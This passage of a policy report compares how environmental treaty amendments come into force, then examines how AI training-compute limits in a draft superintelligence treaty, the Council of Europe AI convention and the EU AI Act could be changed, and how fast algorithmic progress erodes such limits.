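| Aarhus Convention, modified organisms | 27 May 2005 | 20 April 2025 | three-fourths (27 of 35) | original parties | 19.9 |
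| London Protocol, carbon dioxide exports | 30 October 2009 | not in force | two-thirds | all current parties | almost 17 by October 2026 |
| Kyoto Protocol, Doha Amendment | 8 December 2012 | 31 December 2020 | three-fourths (144 of 192) | all current parties | 8.1 |
| Montreal Protocol, Kigali Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 20 ratifications | any party | 2.2 |

The share of parties that must ratify an amendment does not by itself predict how long it takes to enter into force. The Doha Amendment needed three-fourths and took eight years, while the Gaborone Amendment needed only two-thirds and took almost four times as long.

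### CITES: thirty years with the counting rule settled

Originally, only states could join CITES, the 1973 convention that controls international trade in endangered species. In Gaborone, Botswana, the parties adopted an amendment that also lets "regional economic integration organizations" join, which in practice meant the European Community. When such an organisation votes, it casts one vote for each of its member states in the convention, and those states do not vote themselves.

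The CITES amendment clause requires acceptance by two-thirds of the parties but, like Basel's, gives no date for counting them. The parties settled the question at the Gaborone meeting, where they adopted the amendment. Their Resolution Conf. 4.27 interprets the clause as two-thirds of the states that were parties at the time of adoption. The Basel parties took sixteen years to agree on this fixed-time approach.

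Governments could be slow to ratify even when the rule for entry into force was settled. CITES's *Entry into force of the amendment to Article XXI* (2013) lists every acceptance by date. By November 1994, 33 of the 80 original parties had accepted, but no others did for more than four years. Costa Rica deposited the 54th acceptance on 30 September 2013. Another 43 acceptances came from parties that joined later and did not count toward the 54.

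The amendment mattered most to the European Community, whose five members among the 80 original parties had all accepted it by January 1989. The other 49 acceptances it needed had to come from countries that gained little from it. Some may also have disliked the idea of a European bloc vote. The 26 original parties that had not accepted it by October 2013 included the United States, Japan and Russia.

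The Bonn Amendment, an earlier change to CITES, entered into force much faster than the Gaborone Amendment, taking less than eight years from June 1979 to April 1987. It gave the meeting of the parties power over the convention's finances, which affected how the whole treaty was run, whereas the Gaborone Amendment changed who could join.

The Community applied CITES through its own regulation from 1984, so its members had to follow the trade rules even while the delay kept the Community out of the meetings. The EU joined in July 2015.

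### The Aarhus Convention: choosing whom to count

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in its member states rights to environmental information and a say in environmental decisions. The original text left governments wide discretion over how far to apply these rights to genetically modified organisms. In 2005, the parties agreed in Almaty, Kazakhstan, to require governments to inform the public and let it participate before they allow anyone to release such organisms or put them on the market.

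Under Article 14 of the convention, an amendment enters into force after ratification "by at least three fourths of these Parties". The nearest parties that "these" could refer to are those "having ratified, approved or accepted" the amendment, which makes the clause circular in the same way as Basel's. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2008) set out three ways to read it. Two were the current-time and fixed-time approaches, which the Basel parties were then disputing. The third was a "mixed time approach", which bases the target on the number of parties at adoption but counts ratifications by any party, whenever it joined.

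The Commission asked EU governments to support either the fixed-time or the mixed approach because both would bring the amendment into force sooner. It did not argue that either fitted the wording better. As in the Basel dispute, the choice of legal reading depended on the desired result, though here the Commission said so openly.

*Draft decision on the interpretation of article 14 of the Convention* (2007), from UNECE, the UN regional commission that hosts the Aarhus Convention, proposed the fixed-time approach. It relied on the same Vienna Convention rule about later agreements between parties that the UN lawyers had cited for Basel. The legal experts who worked on the draft agreed that nothing more was necessary if every party attended the meeting and supported the decision, but they disagreed about what to do if some were absent. One option, in square brackets, would have delayed the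 decision for six months and let any party block it by objecting. A separate clause treated states that joined later as having agreed to the decision.

The parties chose the fixed-time approach at their meeting in Riga in June 2008. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity puts the resulting target at 27 of the 35 parties at adoption.

The Commission had treated the two quicker methods as roughly equal, but they were more than twelve years apart. The table applies each method to the published ratification dates for CITES and Aarhus. The Aarhus dates come from the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making*.

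| Method | CITES amendment | Aarhus amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time approach (the one used) | in force November 2013 | in force April 2025 |
| Mixed approach | in force August 1999 | in force September 2012 |
| Current-time approach | 22 short in October 2013 | about 3 short in April 2025 |

The fixed-time approach was quicker than the current-time approach in both treaties, as it was for the Ban Amendment, but slower than the mixed approach. It does not count ratifications by states that joined a treaty after the amendment was adopted. This excluded six ratifications of the Aarhus amendment, by Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Slovakia, Sweden and Switzerland. Sweden had deposited its instrument for joining the convention a week before the amendment was adopted in Almaty, but became a party only in August 2005.

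The required fraction also delayed entry into force, because the last few original parties were slow to ratify. Of the 27 ratifications that counted toward the threshold, 22 had arrived by April 2010, within five years of adoption. The other five took almost fifteen more years. A threshold of half the original parties would have brought the amendment into force in July 2009, and a threshold of two-thirds would have done so in October 2016.

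In June 2022 the Working Group of the Parties (2022) named the nine countries whose ratification would still count towards the amendment's entry into force. They were North Macedonia and eight former Soviet republics, including Ukraine. Only one of them needed to ratify, and the group expressed "serious concern" that the amendment was still not in force. According to EPL (2024), a Ukrainian environmental law organisation, 32 parties had ratified by December 2024, but only 26 of those ratifications counted.

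Ukraine's parliament registered a ratification bill in May 2024 and passed it in December. The government deposited its instrument of ratification on 20 January 2025, about eight months after the bill was registered. This brought the amendment into force ninety days later. A different rule for counting ratifications could have made Ukraine's consent unnecessary, but it could not have removed the causes of most of Ukraine's delay in the nineteen years before the bill.

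### The Doha Amendment: in force for one day of its period

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, at first for 2008 to 2012. The Doha Amendment set a second round of limits for 37 countries and the EU, from 1 January 2013 to 31 December 2020.

The parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted the Doha Amendment on 8 December 2012, 24 days before the second commitment period began. The amendment needed acceptance by three-fourths of the parties, followed by a ninety-day wait, so it could not have entered into force on time even with immediate acceptance. The 144th acceptance, which met the threshold, arrived on 2 October 2020, and the amendment entered into force on 31 December, the last day of the period.

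The parties expected a delay before the amendment entered into force, so at Doha they allowed governments to apply it provisionally. They agreed that the others would carry out their commitments from January 2013 as far as their national laws and procedures allowed. The EU already had legislation from 2009 aimed at cutting emissions 20% below their 1990 level by 2020. As with the EU's ban on waste exports, the limits were applied mainly through domestic law until the amendment entered into force. Its entry into force at the end of the commitment period still gave the final accounting of emissions, after 2020, a basis in the treaty.

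Only 38 parties, counting the EU as one, had targets under the Doha Amendment, so at least 106 of the 144 acceptances it needed had to come from countries it did not restrict. Many of those were developing countries that wanted rich countries to cut emissions, but their own acceptance changed nothing at home. Several industrialised countries had also lost interest. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for the second period, and Canada's withdrawal from the protocol took effect a week after the Doha decision.

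Many of the same governments joined the Paris Agreement much faster. It was adopted in December 2015 and entered into force less than eleven months later, after at least 55 parties producing at least 55% of global emissions had joined. By the summer of 2017 it had about 150 parties, more than the Doha Amendment needed. The comparison is imperfect because Paris was a new agreement with strong political attention behind it, and each country chose its own target. Still, it shows that about 144 governments can complete their domestic procedures for a climate agreement in less than eight years.

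### The Kigali Amendment: a low threshold and a reason to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced some of those chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment needed only twenty ratifications, the same number as earlier amendments to the protocol. It had them by November 2017 and entered into force on 1 January 2019, the earliest date its text allowed.

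Without that special provision, the Kigali Amendment would have needed ratification by two-thirds of the protocol's parties, or 132 of 197, which is the default in the parent ozone convention. It reached that number in about 2022, so the low threshold probably brought it into force three or four years sooner. This estimate isolates the threshold's effect better than a comparison of Kigali with Basel, because the amendment, the governments and their incentives are the same.

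Because the amendment needed only 20 ratifications, it could enter into force without binding the largest producers of HFCs. About 65 parties had ratified it when it took effect, but the United States, China and India had not.

Kigali also gave outsiders a reason to join. From 2033, its parties must ban trade in HFCs with non-parties, provided that at least seventy parties have ratified. This second, higher threshold makes sense because a trade ban by twenty countries would leave outsiders plenty of other suppliers. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes minimum participation rules as a response to states' uncertainty about whether others will cooperate. On that reasoning, a high threshold can encourage a government to commit because it will not be bound alone. But that reassurance matters only where being bound imposes a burden,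 and most governments that delayed the Ban Amendment took on no new duty by ratifying.

The Montreal Protocol also helps developing countries pay for compliance, through the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created by amendment in 1990. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) recounts that China and India at first refused to join the protocol because it lacked financial and technical help. The fund probably contributed to their decisions to join.

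Pressure to ratify can also come from outside a treaty. EcoPolitic's *Ukraine ratifies the Kigali Amendment as it was demanded by the EU* reports that the European Commission named ratification among Ukraine's environmental priorities for 2025. Ukraine wants to join the EU, so it had a reason to ratify that had little to do with refrigerants.

Some governments took nearly nine years or longer to ratify the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* records nine new ratifications between August and December 2025, including those of Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Malta. EU law had already restricted HFCs in Malta for years.

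### The London Protocol and provisional application

The London Protocol of 1996 restricts the dumping of waste at sea and forbids parties to export waste for that purpose. This rule became an obstacle to storing captured carbon dioxide under the seabed, because a country without suitable rock formations could not send its carbon dioxide to one that had them. The 2009 amendment permits such exports if the two countries have agreed how to divide responsibility for permits.

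Ten years later, six of the protocol's 53 parties had accepted the amendment, and it needed 36. The main reason seems to have been lack of need rather than opposition. Few countries had storage projects, and those with no carbon dioxide to send or receive had no use for the permission. Because so few parties accepted the amendment, Norway and the Netherlands, which did want to use it, could not rely on it even between themselves.

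In October 2019 the parties agreed to let countries that wanted the amendment apply it provisionally between themselves before it entered into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the negotiating states agree. A government that wants to use this option deposits a declaration with the International Maritime Organization and gives notice of its agreement with the other country. Belgium and Denmark made such an arrangement in 2022. The amendment still lacks the two-thirds it needs to enter into force.

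Provisional application suits this amendment because the amendment grants a permission. Two willing countries can use that permission without anyone else's cooperation, and the other parties lose nothing. Provisional application would have helped the Ban Amendment much less, because willing governments could already ban exports under national law and the others had no reason to apply the ban voluntarily.

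The same protocol also has an opt-out procedure for changes to its annexes, which bind every party that does not object within 100 days. In November 2006 the parties used it to change the first annex to allow carbon dioxide storage under the seabed. The change took effect in February 2007, just over three months later, while the amendment allowing export of carbon dioxide for storage is still not in force. The storage rule was at least as significant as the export rule, so the difference in procedure explains much of the gap in timing.

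### Basel's own annexes

The closest comparison for the Ban Amendment is a change to the Basel Convention's own technical annexes. Such a change binds every party that does not opt out. At COP-14 in 2019, the parties used this method to extend the prior informed consent procedure to most mixed and contaminated plastic waste.

According to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX to the Convention*, the depositary circulated the plastic waste amendments on 24 September 2019. Canada, China and Turkey gave notice within six months that they could not accept them. The amendments took effect for every other party on 24 March 2020, ten months after adoption, and the new controls applied from 1 January 2021, the date the COP had chosen. Canada withdrew its objection at the end of 2020.

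Only three of the 187 parties objected. When the Ban Amendment received its last necessary ratification in September 2019, 90 parties had not ratified it. Most of them had never declared opposition to the ban, so an opt-out procedure would probably have bound them.

The electronic waste amendments took longer. The parties adopted them in June 2022, and they took effect on 1 January 2025 for every party that had not notified the depositary of non-acceptance. According to the Basel Convention's *E-waste Amendments* page, the depositary circulated them on 1 July 2024, so the six-month objection period began two years after adoption. They took this long because their start date was set in advance, which gave customs authorities and firms time to prepare, and not because they needed a particular government to act.

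The annex changes were also easier to accept because they extend the consent procedure to more kinds of waste, whereas the Ban Amendment forbids some shipments outright. If the parties could have adopted the ban by opt-out, more than three governments would probably have objected, likely including Canada, Australia and Japan. The ban would still have bound the EU countries in 1996 or 1997, and the objectors would be in the same position as they are today.

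### What statistical research shows

Case studies are a biased sample of treaty amendments, because people write about the slow ones. Laurens, Hollway and Morin studied 371 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. Of these, 230 (62%) had never had an amendment or an additional protocol.

The researchers modelled the time from a treaty's signature to its first change, and from each change to the next. The results are hazard ratios, the factors by which a feature multiplies the chance of a change at any given moment. Treaties with a clause on amendments or additions had about twice the chance of changing as treaties without one. For amendments alone, the factor was 5.2, and for treaties with a regular meeting of governments it was 4.6.

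The strongest predictor of a treaty change was the share of signatories that had not ratified the original treaty. A change was 26 to 42 times as likely, depending on the model, when no signatories had ratified as when all had. Few treaties move between those extremes, so a smaller difference is more informative. On the lower estimate, a change was 39% more likely with each ten-point fall in the share that had ratified. The researchers argue that holdouts reveal their dissatisfaction, and the other parties change the treaty to win them over, as they did with the ozone fund. The data show only an association, and an unpopular treaty could need more changes for other reasons.

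Treaties that gained more new members also changed more often. The study does not discuss the problem this creates under the current-time approach, where accessions that encourage parties to adopt amendments also raise the number of ratifications those amendments need.

The study measures how often treaties change, not how long each amendment takes, so it cannot show whether a three-fourths rule is slower than a two-thirds rule. Laurens and colleagues call for more research on when states "slow-walk ratification". Analyzing waiting times would require the ratification dates for many amendments, including those that never entered into force.

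Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, examined 491 amendment procedures from a population of 691 environmental treaties. More treaties now include such a procedure, but most of the procedures protect each state's ability to oppose a change, usually through a veto over adoption. This has changed little in recent decades. Treaties whose members differ greatly in power are less likely to have an amendment procedure, and the procedures they do have tend to protect state consent more strongly. Bélanger and Morin infer that powerful states do not want others to change the terms without their consent.

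Procedures that make change easier usually let unwilling states stay out. Under the Stockholm Convention on persistent chemicals, a party may declare when it joins that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies them. The list grew quickly, with twenty substances added to the original twelve by the time of the survey, but the parties no longer had the same obligations. China had accepted eleven of the additions, India eight and Australia none.

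### Why procedure is only part of the explanation

Disagreement over an amendment's content is an alternative explanation for delay. It fits the Ban Amendment and the industrialised countries that turned away from Kyoto, but it fits several other cases badly. In February 2001 the parties to the Espoo Convention, which covers environmental assessment of projects with effects across borders, agreed to open it to countries outside the UN's European region. That amendment entered into force thirteen and a half years later, on 26 August 2014 (IISD 2014). A similar amendment to the UN's Water Convention was adopted in November 2003 and entered into force in February 2013. Its parties had expressed a "unanimous desire" to let in other countries as soon as possible, according to a decision in the International Environmental Agreements Database.

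The amendment on nuclear material was also uncontroversial in principle. The original convention mainly protected material during international transport, and the amendment extended this to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. Governments adopted it by consensus in 2005, and four summits of national leaders between 2010 and 2016 promoted nuclear security. The United States strongly supported the amendment, and its Senate approved ratification in 2008, but Congress did not pass the necessary criminal legislation until 2015.

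That delay came from domestic politics, and changing the international threshold would not have shortened it. The current-time approach also lengthened the overall wait, because the convention grew from roughly 110 parties to 152 while governments were ratifying. This raised the number of ratifications needed from about 75 to 102. Both causes operated at once, and the published totals do not show exactly how many years each added.

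Lack of money and staff also slows governments down. Laurens, writing separately for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, cites developing countries' financial constraints, along with political resistance and differing interests. A small environment ministry may have dozens of agreements to deal with, and it has little reason to start with one that adds no protection and requires no action. Wealthy governments delay too. Belgium ratified the Espoo amendment in June 2024, 23 years after its adoption and almost ten years after it entered into force, according to the United Nations record.

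Many of these delays involved countries with little incentive to ratify. When an amendment needs ratification by a set share of all parties, as the CITES and Doha amendments did, it depends partly on countries that have nothing at stake. Those countries rarely refuse, but they put off ratifying. A lower threshold means fewer of them are needed, counting ratifications by countries that join the treaty later lets willing newcomers take their place, and an opt-out rule treats their silence as agreement. Each of these rules can save years when the problem is indifference.

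Under every procedure in the table, a government that rejects an amendment can stay outside it, so none of them overcomes real opposition. The Ban Amendment had 22 ratifications by the end of 2000, so a threshold of twenty would have brought it into force that year. By then the EU's export ban was already two years old, and the amendment would still not have bound Canada, Japan or the United States.

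## 2024 to 2026: how AI agreements and laws provide for changing a limit

As of late November 2026, no treaty limits the computation used to train an AI model. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, have begun to discuss AI risks but have not announced a training limit. A research institute's draft treaty includes rules for changing such a limit, and a European Union law includes rules for changing the amount of training computation at which certain duties apply. A Council of Europe convention on human rights, the only AI treaty that governments have opened for signature in recent years, contains no numerical limit, but its amendment rule would apply if its members wanted to add one.

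### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to use it to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

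The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that they also agreed on basic safety rules, but other accounts do not confirm this.

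A training limit looks unlikely under the current US administration. On the day of the summit, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The United States and China also still disagree about American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. That dispute matters because inspectors would probably have to track those chips to enforce a training limit.

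### The thresholds in the draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed text, a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. Its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction if built with present methods. The treaty would stop work towards AI far more capable than people until researchers can make it safe, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think could take decades.

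The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs while it adjusts a model. It has three thresholds:

| Type of training | Computation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | more than 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Further training of an existing model | more than 10^23 FLOP | banned |
| Any training run | more than 10^22 FLOP, up to the relevant ban | needs approval and monitoring |
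| Any training run | less than 10^22 FLOP | free |

A developer with sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The approval rule would therefore not affect most hobbyists, but the ban would affect many companies. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24.

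Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level of current models because better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same computation. They point out that earlier arms treaties also set limits below existing levels. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, for example, made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a kiloton is the same amount of explosive energy today. A FLOP limit, however, loses some of its effect each year unless somebody lowers it or research on better training methods stops. The draft would restrict that research and let officials change the thresholds quickly. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

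### Thirty days on one official's authority

The draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. The Technical Body tracks chips and checks training runs day to day. The Council can dismiss the Technical Body's head, the Director-General, at any time during the four-year term.

The Director-General can change a FLOP threshold immediately if "inaction poses a security risk", but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. For example, if a laboratory found a training method that needs a third of the usual computation, the Director-General could lower the threshold for the ban from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the new limit would bind every party that day. If the United States approved the change and China did not reply, the limit would return to 10^24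 after thirty days. Article III has no rule on whether the Director-General could then make the same change again.

The power applies to "changes", which could include raising a limit. In practice it would mostly be used to lower one, because it is hard to see how not allowing more training could be an urgent security risk.

The draft is less clear about changes that are not urgent. One clause lets the Technical Body "modify" the thresholds, while another lets it propose changes to technical definitions. Each Council member may veto its decisions, and the commentary suggests that a decision stands unless a member does so. If so, a government's inaction would let an ordinary change stand but would end an urgent one after thirty days. It seems odd to make urgent changes harder to keep in force. Negotiators would need to settle this before signing, since the Basel parties spent sixteen years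 on one unclear clause.

The Technical Body could decide when to propose a change by testing legally trained models to see what they can do at each level of computation. It could also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, from the ban. The Council could veto these exemptions too.

### Amendments without ratification

Changes to the treaty's main articles, including its purposes and the structure of its institutions, require a formal amendment. The Executive Council proposes it and sends it to all parties with an explanation. Under Article XIV, amendments "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council". The draft treaty has no ratification stage or waiting period for amendments, so one could take effect the day the two governments agree to it.

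Other parties can send recommendations, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. All parties may attend a review conference held every three years after the treaty enters into force, but the article gives the conference no power to change anything.

Ratification within the two member countries might still delay an amendment. The draft does not address whether an American or Chinese representative would need approval at home before voting in the Council. If a change needed the consent of the US Senate, that step would restore some of the delay that the draft removes internationally.

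### Why the authors want limits to be hard to relax

The procedure is meant to allow fast changes while protecting the limits from political pressure. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve a change. They also argue that the consensus rule makes it "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds", since a government that wanted to allow larger training runs would have to persuade its main rival. But they warn that without careful review, overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

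Requiring consensus makes a limit as hard to tighten as to relax, at least formally. A government that wanted to keep the 10^24 limit after the danger had grown could block a lower one by withholding approval. This is a weakness if the main risk is that limits become too loose over time.

Another clause offsets much of each country's power to block a lower limit. Every training run above 10^22 FLOP, anywhere in the world, needs written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either may refuse. The article does not list the grounds for refusal. If China blocked a lower limit, American inspectors could reject every run between the level Washington wanted and the existing limit of 10^24 FLOP, which would have nearly the same effect as lowering it. Neither country could raise the limit this way. In practice, the draft makes the limit easier to tighten than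 to relax, though more because of the inspection rule than the amendment procedure.

### The objection that other states have no say

Under this draft, a country such as France or India would join a treaty that two other governments could change without its agreement. Most treaties, including the Basel Convention, would not bind it to a change it had not accepted.

These countries would agree to the procedure when they join the treaty, which international law allows. The United Nations Charter has a similar rule, but its amendments need ratification by two-thirds of the members. The draft requires no vote outside the Executive Council, which could use an amendment to change the treaty's purposes or its own powers. A parliament that ratified the treaty would be accepting such changes before seeing them.

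A country that disliked an amendment could leave, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and claim that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would also have to hand over or disable every group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, others could still take what the draft calls Protective Actions against it, ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

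The stronger answer is that opting out would defeat the purpose of a training limit. When Canada stays outside the Ban Amendment, the ban still stops Germany from exporting hazardous waste to developing countries. But if one country with enough chips stayed outside a lower training limit, it could build the system that the limit exists to prevent. People who believe that a single such system could kill everyone have good reason to reject opt-outs, while those who doubt this will see a treaty that gives two powers control over other countries' AI industries. The disagreement over the amendment rule is therefore mostly about how dangerous the technology is, and better drafting would not settle it.

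Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may get seats on the Council, and they leave the choice to negotiators. Each new member would have a veto. Suppose every member had a 90% chance of approving a given change and decided independently of the others. All members would approve it 81% of the time on a Council of two, 59% on a Council of five and 35% on a Council of ten. Real governments influence one another, so the actual figures would differ, but a larger Council would still find it harder to tighten a limit.

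Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for their treaty, and they outline stages that could lead to it. Early stages include a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and a secure channel between their officials. The statement on military decisions and the incident channel resemble these steps. Later, the two countries would notify each other of large training runs and then negotiate the limit itself, but neither government has announced anything of that kind.

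### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its convention on artificial intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It sets no limit on training and would be an awkward place to add one, because it excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Its closest provision to a ban is a duty to assess whether certain uses of AI need one.

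The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the European Union has ratified, on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs four more ratifications, and at least three must still come from member states because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

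Its amendment rule is stricter than Basel's. Under Article 28, the conference of the parties gives an opinion on a proposed amendment, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member states, decides whether to approve it. The amendment then enters into force only after every party has accepted it (R = N in the notation used for the Basel dispute). A single government can therefore hold up the change for all the others simply by not completing its acceptance.

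Requiring every party's acceptance removes the argument about what three-fourths means, but it leaves open whether a state that joins while an amendment is pending must accept it too. Presumably it must, so each new party would raise the number of ratifications needed by one, instead of by 0.75 as under Basel's current-time approach. If the Ban Amendment had needed every party's acceptance, it would have been 90 short in September 2019, when it reached the number it actually needed.

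Governments that wanted a training limit could avoid this rule by writing a separate treaty. The convention's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and a new instrument could have its own entry-into-force threshold and amendment procedure. It would bind only states that ratified it. The conference of the parties may also make recommendations on how to interpret the convention, much as the Basel parties did in 2011, but an interpretation could hardly create a FLOP limit where the text has none.

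### The EU's number and who can change it

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all member states, does set a FLOP threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Such a model is classed as posing a systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties, including testing it and reporting serious incidents. The law does not forbid the training. DeepSeek-V3, which the draft agreement would have banned, falls well below the EU's threshold.

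The EU AI Act's drafters expected its training-computation threshold to be revised. Recital 111, a passage explaining the law's reasoning, calls training computation "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do and describes 10^25 as an initial threshold. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the number as technology develops. The Commission does this by delegated act, which changes a limited part of a law without the full legislative process.

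The Commission adopts the measure and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit. Either may object within three months and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new number takes effect in every member state without ratification by national parliaments. No government can opt out, and a government cannot block the change alone because an objection in the Council needs a qualified majority, a weighted vote of the member governments.

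In the EU, as with the Basel Convention's technical annexes, doing nothing counts as consent, but a government cannot opt out of a change by objecting to it. A successful objection stops the change for all members, and an unsuccessful one leaves the objector bound.

The Commission can also make exceptions for individual models without changing the threshold. It may designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, for example after an alert from the law's scientific panel. A provider above the threshold may try to show that its model does not present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm article. Judging each model on its own evidence is more accurate than applying a general rule but takes more staff and expertise.

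The easy procedure allows a quick change, but the Commission still has to decide to make one, and so far it has not changed the number. A copy of the law stored in September 2026 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* still has 10^25, more than two years after the EU adopted the law. The Commission may have judged that the number was still suitable, or that its power over individual models was enough.

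### What happens when a government does nothing

Most delays in the treaties described earlier came from governments that did nothing. The procedures treat inaction and objection very differently:

| Change | Government that does nothing | Government that objects |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention, main text | adds no ratification, so it can delay the change | stays outside |
| Basel Convention, technical annexes | is bound after six months | stays outside |
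| Draft AI agreement, urgent threshold change | Council member: the change lapses after thirty days; other party: is bound | Council member: can end it; other party: is bound |
| Draft AI agreement, amendment | Council member: blocks it; other party: is bound | Council member: blocks it; other party: is bound |
| Council of Europe convention | blocks it for everyone | blocks it for everyone |
| EU AI Act, FLOP number | is bound | is bound, unless enough others also object |

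Only the draft agreement and the EU law can quickly impose a single new limit on states that dislike it. EU members accept this within institutions where they have votes, elected representatives and a court, but most parties to the draft agreement would have none of these.

Scher and colleagues mention a possible compromise in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. If the convention's Executive Council recommends a technical change, it takes effect unless a party objects within ninety days. If a party objects, the question goes to the conference of all the parties. A similar clause in an AI treaty would give smaller states a way to contest a new threshold, though the old one might still apply for some months.

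## What waiting for ratification would do to an AI training limit

When the Ban Amendment entered into force in 2019, it forbade the same shipments it would have forbidden in 1995. A training limit measured in FLOP would weaken over a wait that long, because better training methods would allow developers to train more capable models within the same limit.

### How quickly a FLOP limit loosens

Researchers measure this improvement by how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach a fixed level of capability. They usually call it algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for much of it.

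The standard estimate is that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Anson Ho and others calculated this in 2024 from models of 2012 to 2023, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI staff wrote the draft treaty and used the threefold figure in it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three sources that put the gain at three to four times a year, one of which is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

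A newer calculation gives a sixfold fall. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted a simple relation:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training computation, k is how much capability rises with computation alone, and b is what better methods add. Because models in the same family share a training recipe, k can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within a family. The average across three families of Meta's LLaMA models was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

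The result depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family gives a fourfold saving and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold saving, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year if computation stayed constant, compared with 0.55 for the leading models, whose developers were also using more computation. On these figures, AI would still advance at about half its recent pace under an unchanged training limit.

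Developers who only want to match what others have already done can save more computation. MIRI's post found that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the least computation used to reach a given capability level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The author expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, thought the figure was an overestimate.

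Developers can catch up using little computation through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. A limit on new training would leave existing large models available for distillation.

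In the Epoch AI essay, Ho says his own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers seldom publish their training computation, and capability tests go out of date quickly. None of the estimates fully captures improvements in post-training, the further training that makes a basic model more useful.

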